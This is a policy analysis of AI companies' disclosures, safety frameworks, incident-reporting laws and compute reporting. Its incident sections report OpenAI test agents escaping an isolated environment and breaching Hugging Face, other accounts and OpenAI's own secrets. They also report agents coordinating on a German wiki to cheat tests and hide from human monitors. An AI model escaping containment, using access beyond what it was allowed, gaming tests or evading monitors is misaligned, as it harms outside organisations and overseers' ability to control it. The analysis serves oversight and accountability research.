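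The evidence better supports the prediction that companies first stop disclosing the details rivals could use. Companies earned 27 percent of the available points for disclosures about what goes into a model, compared with 46 percent for the model itself and 49 percent for what happens after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points in the first group. Fewer companies described the stages of their training than in earlier editions, and AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

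Rivalry may not be the only motive for secrecy, however. Secrecy about training data also protects companies from copyright owners, who are suing several of them. xAI has gone to court over a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI asked an appeals court in November to reverse a ruling that let the state enforce the law while the case continued. The summaries need not list individual works, so an illustrator could not use one to confirm that a particular drawing was included, and a rival would not learn much from one. No company published the overlap between its training data and its test questions, a figure that could embarrass a developer but would be of little use to competitors.

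Follow-up questions have the strongest support of the three. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 questions after seeing their draft scores. Their scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Eleven of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft had published nothing about that protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, partly because the researchers had asked.

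Some companies disclosed more after these researchers asked them to, even though the researchers have no power over them. This is surprising because the prediction was that reports would stay thin until companies had to answer to a reader. Companies with high scores are the most likely to reply, so the gains may overstate what a request would achieve with the rest. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did not respond in 2025, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part.

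## Safety frameworks and incident reports

A model card describes a single model, while a safety framework sets out what a company will do if any of its models crosses a danger threshold. The company commits to certain safeguards and may also promise to stop work until they are ready.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for hacking ability. A model is "High" if it could remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

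*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) describes what each level triggers. At High, OpenAI is supposed to tighten its security, guard against misuse, and guard against deceptive behaviour by the model when staff use it heavily for research. At Critical, it has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The company also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can override it. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index urged OpenAI to remove that power. The index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

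### Twelve frameworks scored

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Twenty had signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments. If all twelve were among them, 60 percent of signatories had published a framework, about the same as the submission rate for the latest arms trade reports.

Most of the frameworks contain few promises that an outsider could hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

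Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores against their standards are not very surprising. It is fairer to compare a company with what its competitors already promise. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
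|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or bring in auditors without any advance in AI research. Yet only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies earned no credit for internal audit.

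The thresholds are often vague. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several compared their risks with those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

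Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in the text, so a company whose framework contains few commitments might still be careful in practice. They also accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the science is unsettled. But readers can't test a promise that is compatible with almost anything the company later does.

The frameworks became more complete in the first half of 2026, but some promises weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Its reviewers graded the frameworks from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

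### The legal duties

California's SB 53 gave these promises legal force in January 2026. It requires developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. They must also review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The state doesn't prescribe what the framework should say.

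Every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

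Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model poses what the law calls systemic risk has 15 days to tell the AI Office about a serious incident, or two days if the incident is among the gravest. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, whereas California lets each company choose its own criteria.

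| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | 15 days, or 2 days for the most severe | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both California and the EU penalise false statements. SB 53 bans misleading claims about compliance with a framework or about catastrophic risk. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The EU rule's explicit mention of incomplete information matters because omissions were the most common fault in the arms trade reports.

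### What the fines can deter

The honesty condition, *p* > *g* / (*g* + *F*), gives the chance of detection above which an honest report is the better choice. Suppose a company gains $50 million by releasing a model a few weeks early without the safeguards its framework requires, and falsely states that it complied. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the state would have to catch and punish such a company more than 50/51 of the time, or about 98 percent, to make honesty the better choice.

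Under the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The required chance falls to 50/650, or about 8 percent.

The EU figure is too optimistic because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission set the fine at a tenth of the limit, the required chance of punishment would rise to 45 percent. California's figure is too pessimistic if a prosecutor can count several violations in one release. But for an 8 percent chance of punishment to be enough, the fines would have to total about $600 million, which would take roughly 600 separate violations.

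Fines for breaking a framework also reward vague frameworks, because a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Longer biological weapons forms pose a similar problem, since they might drive states away. No one has shown that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their pause pledges, and some companies cited competition instead, but the law does give them an incentive to do so. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear.

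### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High for hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that has also criticised OpenAI's model cards, alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law. The group argued that the High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

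OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it had already conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when strong hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

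Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the note, which drew attention to a weakness in its own rules. But the company handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It was unsure of the model's hacking ability, so it assumed the worst and applied the safeguards against misuse. It was also unsure about the model's autonomy, but there it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary, even though it acknowledged in the same card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

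In the card, OpenAI also described its monitoring of models that its own staff use. It reviewed activity after the fact, and admitted that this monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Detection was easy in this case because the framework and the system card were both public. Enforcement depends on whether a prosecutor can prove what an unclear sentence required, and a $1 million fine might deter very little even if the case is strong.

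### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices a test agent reaching the internet without permission |
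| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal system, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests of hacking ability |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
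| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the breach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had stopped the intrusion and informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Its records contained more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Fifteen state attorneys general later disputed this, writing that OpenAI learned it was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave a similar account.

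OpenAI's statement is true only in a narrow sense. Its staff responded to an internal alert, but that alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned different activity. They recognised the connection a day later, partly because stolen credentials they had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out and told the public a day later, well inside the 15 days that California allows for reportable incidents. But the intrusion was already public, and both Hugging Face and law enforcement were investigating it. OpenAI's quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if nobody outside the company had noticed.

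### How complete OpenAI's account was

OpenAI expanded its disclosure over five weeks. Its first statement covered only the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July it added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.

On the same day, an executive at the cloud computing company Modal Labs confirmed that an OpenAI agent had compromised one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

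OpenAI then published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights its findings that agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Revisions like these are normal while a company is still investigating, and they came much faster than Syria's amendments to its chemical declaration. Still, anyone who relied on the first statement for a week would have underestimated the number of victims.

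OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, to review what the models had done. Their 91-page analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, so it left out the breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the specific instructions the company had given the models and was less technical than Hugging Face's.

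METR said OpenAI set an excellent precedent by handing over about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. Critics focused on the terms of the review. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for future access and have to weigh that against how hard they press the company. Factories in Gujarat had similar power over the auditors they hired, although OpenAI's transcripts gave the reviewers a lot of evidence that would be hard to fabricate.

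The new Illinois audits could reduce this problem, but only if the companies don't get to choose lenient auditors.

### The hijacked wiki

A second incident had no corporate victim to announce it. OpenAI agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to share tips on cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Outside researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting pages in June.

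According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that the company knew before the public did.

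OpenAI argued that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The lack of a standard is a fair point, and the company promised to publish its own reporting framework. The comparison with earlier disclosures is less convincing, because two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them it refused to answer.

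The European Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report before the news broke, it told a regulator that could fine it without telling the public or Congress. If it filed afterwards, the report adds little evidence of candour.

### The attorneys general and Astra

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who speak out and stop hacking tests of that kind until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama sent a subpoena later that month.

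The attorneys general of the 15 states, which did not include California, New York or Illinois, relied on general laws, such as those on consumer protection and data privacy. This suggests that states can demand a company's records without specialised AI laws. A self-report can also lead to such demands, since the letter repeatedly quoted OpenAI's own statement.

Outside experts argued that the models in the July breach had crossed the Critical threshold because the models had worked for days without human direction and exploited previously unknown flaws. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this view. But he conceded that the rule refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the ones the models exploited might not qualify.

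OpenAI did not directly answer when Fortune asked whether the models had reached Critical, but said it would review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation. On 25 July, it had already stopped all work with the main research model involved, which is close to what a Critical rating would have required for that model.

In August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, and the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security. It said the new controls had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does, although OpenAI made the decision under intense scrutiny.

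OpenAI also asked California to go beyond incident reporting and require developers to monitor models during training and testing. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that tougher rules could protect large developers from smaller rivals, but he also thought they might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

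### The European Commission's questions

In October the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about models that had hacked outside organisations. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

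The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt this. If the exemption applies, the strongest enforcement powers in any of these laws would not cover testing, where the most serious known incidents occurred.

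### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems before release. Both announcements came in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

That order suggests that the two companies searched their records because of what had happened at OpenAI, and that their normal monitoring had missed the incidents or had not flagged them as worth reporting. Or they may have known about the incidents already and decided to disclose them once a competitor had spoken. Either way, one company's disclosure seems to have prompted two others.

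Before July, outsiders would have counted no cases of models hacking real organisations during tests at the three companies. These disclosures also show that this count was weak evidence that no such cases had occurred.

### Counting incident reports

California has not published how many incident reports it has received under SB 53. The first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's list of required reports shows no summary filed yet (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

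The Hugging Face breach will probably not be in it. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Under the law's definition, loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Stealing data from another company does not meet the first test, and whether it meets the second is debatable.

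CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain individual incident reports through records requests, and that the state may redact the versions it shares with legislators. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the required contents are the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, so even officials may get fairly little detail.

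Large developers send the same office confidential summaries of internal risks. Those summaries could have covered some of the early warnings at OpenAI, but outsiders cannot tell.

A published count would still be hard to interpret, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report that they have had no incidents. A yearly statement that a company had looked for incidents and found none would help, especially if it described how the company had looked.

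### Were the thresholds read generously?

The prediction that reporters would read vague thresholds in their own favour was partly right. OpenAI chose the reading of its ambiguous safeguard rule that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex without extra work, and treated the wiki as the same sort of misbehaviour it had already disclosed. In July it did not say publicly whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached Critical.

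Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and it accepted delays when it rated Astra Critical. It also publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, though no American law required it to.

Existing safeguards and outside attention seem to explain the difference between these cases. A High rating mainly required safeguards on how customers used the model, and OpenAI had already built a similar system for biological risks, while the rule about deceptive models would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not have. Other people were also already watching at the time of the Astra decision and the Hugging Face disclosure. These are only a handful of decisions by one company, so the pattern may not hold for others.

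California received no report of the breach mainly because the legal threshold for reporting is high, not because the law is vague. The state's official thought it was clear that the breach fell below the threshold. A more precise definition with the same emphasis on deaths and injuries would have produced the same result. To learn of such events, lawmakers would need to lower the threshold, perhaps by covering any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

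### How late did the omissions come out?

| Incident | When it happened | Public by | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Breach of a Modal Labs customer | Mid-July | 28 July | Modal Labs and OpenAI |
| Breach of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Hijacked wiki | About two months, including June | Early September | Reuters and outside researchers |

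The prediction that serious omissions would surface late and through outsiders was fairly accurate about the role of outsiders. They were the first to reveal the Hugging Face breach and the wiki, and they helped reveal the breach at Modal Labs. But OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the breach of its own systems, and as far as is known, Anthropic and Meta came forward without an outside accusation.

The prediction was too pessimistic about timing. The delays ranged from days to a few months, compared with years for most of the false arms control declarations. The standard that an omission is late if it emerges after the model's release is hard to apply, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking. Companies will probably have more incidents involving unreleased models, since they test their strongest models internally first.

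An incident is easier to check when it has a victim outside the developer. A hacked company can detect the attack and publish its own account, which readers can compare with the developer's, much as an arms importer's report can expose an exporter's mistake. When an incident stays inside a developer's own network, there is no second party to report it. The same is true of a laboratory that a country leaves out of its biological weapons report.

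A duty to report near misses might have helped. If a 15-day deadline had applied to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. But the staff who handled the alert saw no need to stop the test, so they might not have recognised anything to report.

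How authorities treat companies that come forward will also affect how early the next incident becomes known. OpenAI's disclosures helped prompt a letter from 15 states, a subpoena and questions from Brussels, and Anthropic's also prompted questions from Brussels. Those responses may be justified, but they raise *g* for a company whose incident nobody else has noticed. To offset this, regulators would have to punish concealment much more heavily than a promptly reported incident.

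## Reports of computing power

Computing power, or compute, should be the easiest AI disclosure for outsiders to check, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and a great deal of electricity, and other companies usually supply some of these. An incident inside a developer's own network, by contrast, may leave no trace elsewhere. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute fairly well, but they know much less about how much of it went into a particular model.

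### The likeness to uranium

Nuclear inspectors can check a plant's accounts because uranium comes in measurable amounts, few suppliers produce it, and both parties to a shipment keep records. Compute has similar features. A training run takes a definite number of operations, only a few companies design the most advanced chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. Developers all use a great many of these chips to train the largest models, though AI Frontiers' argument that AI needs no scarce ingredient is true of small models.

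Other companies often hold records of the computing power an AI developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which know how many chips each customer had and for how long.

### Where the likeness ends

Inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium figure by testing traces left in a plant, but computing operations leave no traces to test. A chip used for training is physically the same afterward as one used to answer customers' questions, and checkers can't tell from the finished model how many operations went into it. They have to rely on records, which the developer may control.

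Companies also use the same chips for many kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and running its models for users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its models. The number of chips a company has therefore doesn't show how it uses them.

A growing share of training also comes after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, the developer might have the model practise tasks and reward good answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development as a whole, including experiments. A report of final-run compute alone would have shown a decline even though total development compute probably grew.

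More compute doesn't always produce a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. The amount of compute used is a less reliable sign of danger than the amount of highly enriched uranium held, because 10^26 operations might produce a strong model or a disappointing one.

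### Who has to report

The United States was the first country to impose a broad reporting duty. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

That second duty could have been the more useful one, because officials would have had two records to compare, much as researchers compare arms exporters' reports with importers'. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but never finalized the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The government did not publish the reports it had received, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or accurate they were.

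California's legislature also tried to get a second record, from the operators of computing clusters. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them to check who their customers were, according to CSIS. Later state laws in California and New York put duties only on developers.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
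| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, in confidence | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Nobody; the public report need not include it | In force since January 2026 |

New York adopted California's threshold, which determines whom the law covers in both states. Each developer calculates for itself whether it is covered. According to the National Law Review, California requires a developer's public report on a new model to include details such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not its training compute.

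The European duty is stronger, partly because of its timing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. According to a recital in the EU AI Act, developers plan their compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. Like the nuclear operators who use electronic mailboxes, they may have to commit to a statement before anyone can see the result.

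Europe's threshold may soon be too low to single out the most powerful models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and governments had urged it to. The Commission can designate a smaller model as risky, which partly answers the objection that a fixed number misses small but dangerous models.

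### How the rules count later training

Two honest developers could report quite different computing totals for the same model, depending on what they include. Biden's order did not specify how to treat later training. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The European Commission (2025) gave much more detailed guidance. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples privately and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of "reward models", which score another model's answers.

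Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the European method. California's law does not mention generated data, so the developer could argue that its total is 8 × 10^25, below the state's threshold, and avoid the law without misstating any number.

The European method also has a gap, because developers who train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, do not have to count the compute that went into the large model. The small model could therefore fall below the threshold even though most of its ability came from a model far above it. Counting all of the large model's compute would be unfair to developers who make many small models from one large one, but leaving it out entirely seems too generous.

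Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a model reported at between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. This standard is much looser than that of nuclear accounting, but the looseness matters only for models near the threshold.

### What companies publish

Compute is among the subjects that AI companies disclose least about. Wan and colleagues found that companies earned an average of 26 percent of the points on the nine compute questions in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compared with 15 percent for the properties of training data and 75 percent for advice on safe use by customers.

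Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored no points for disclosing compute, and Google, Amazon and xAI scored one each. The companies whose models probably used the most compute were the least open about it, so regulators lack the figures they most need.

IBM's disclosure also shows why a single figure can mislead. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. Reporting only the cost of the final pre-training run would have left out four-fifths of the total.

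### A worked estimate

When a developer publishes no figure, outsiders can estimate one from its hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

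Take Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. That is what 100,000 chips would do in about 102 days, or 8.86 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. With a utilisation of 40 percent, the sum is

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.86 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26

Assuming a utilisation of 30 or 50 percent instead gives 2.6 × 10^26 or 4.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 5 × 10^26, which would require a utilisation of about 57 percent, a little above the usual range.

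The formula is simple, but outsiders rarely know the inputs. The chip-hours for Grok 4 are estimated from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much the company scaled up, and xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90 percent range of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. With a factor of 3, Grok 4's total would lie between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27, clearly above California's threshold. With a factor of 10, the range would start below it, at 5 × 10^25, and nobody could be sure from the estimate alone that the law covered the model.

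Most estimates for leading models are imprecise. Epoch AI listed 33 models, released up to mid-2025, that had probably used at least 10^25 operations, and 22 others that it could not rule out. It rated only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. None of those 9 was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which made 19 of the 33 models.

Where hardware details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores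 depend partly on the compute they use while answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use for them.

Estimates of the same model's training compute can also fall on different sides of a legal threshold. CSIS counted GPT-4.5 among three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May 2026, but Epoch AI's earlier list had put it at 6.4 × 10^25.

### Chip sales and spending

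Chip makers' sales figures are the broadest check on a developer's compute, and the developer doesn't control them. They are like the suppliers' records that exposed Iraq's purchases of growth medium, but a training run is much harder to pick out from a large company's other work.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of the total. The width of the estimate's range is almost 30 times that number. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness at big plants, but the error is far larger here.

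Sales figures also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Anyone looking for an undeclared training run would also have to account for the remaining compute.

Company accounts can help narrow this down. Epoch AI used the financial disclosures of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare their spending on research compute with the cost of their final training runs. A company that misleads investors about its spending can face lawsuits, so accounts may be more reliable than a voluntary statement about a model, although they give spending rather than the number of computing operations.

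### Cloud records

Cloud providers' records are probably the best check available, because they link a particular customer to a number of chips and a period of time, and so can directly contradict a developer's report. Some providers also compete with their customers, which gives them little reason to cover for one that under-reports. For example, SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

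But a cloud provider may not know what a customer is doing with the chips, and a developer could split a training run among several providers. Regulators would need access to all the providers' records to add up the computing power used, and no law in Europe or the United States now routinely gives them that. Google and Meta largely use their own data centres, so they are both provider and developer.

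### Power use and site visits

Electricity use is hard to hide at this scale. Each H100 in a large cluster needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including power for servers and cooling, according to Epoch AI's formula. The 32,000 chips in the example above would draw about 44 megawatts. A power company's meter could confirm that a site used that much, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment.

Power records have some of the same limits as chip sales records. OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, but 44 megawatts would be about 2 percent of the later figure. A site also may not depend on a power company. According to Epoch AI, mobile gas turbines appear to have supplied most of the electricity while xAI was training Grok 4, so the best outside record might be a gas supplier's.

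Inspectors on site could count chips, read serial numbers and compare them with sales records, much as American and Russian inspectors matched missiles to a database. This could confirm how much equipment a company had, but the inspectors would still need its logs to learn what the chips had done. The European Commission can demand information and access to a model, but the powers it lists in its guidance do not include visiting data centres.

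These checks work best together. If a developer reported 10^25 operations, but its cloud provider had rented it 100,000 chips for three months and the site's electricity use showed that the chips were in heavy use, the developer would have to explain what else they were doing. The explanation might be true, since the developer could have been running a popular product or many experiments.

### Governments' own computing

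Governments report almost nothing about the compute they use themselves. No treaty requires a state to declare its AI chips, data centres or training runs, and the UN has no register for them. The duties described so far apply to companies, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A few public sources give partial information about governments' computing power. Some governments enter their supercomputers in the TOP500, a voluntary public ranking, but Chinese centres largely stopped entering their fastest machines in the early 2020s. US agencies publish lists of how they use AI, but the lists omit the compute involved, and there are exemptions for national security. California has asked for a report on CalCompute by January 2027, but the report will be a plan for a public computing cluster that does not exist yet.

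Private researchers therefore supply most of the figures, as they did for the arms trade before the UN Register began. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Researchers can estimate the capacity of a known commercial site, but a military data centre might be underground or look like any other building on a base.

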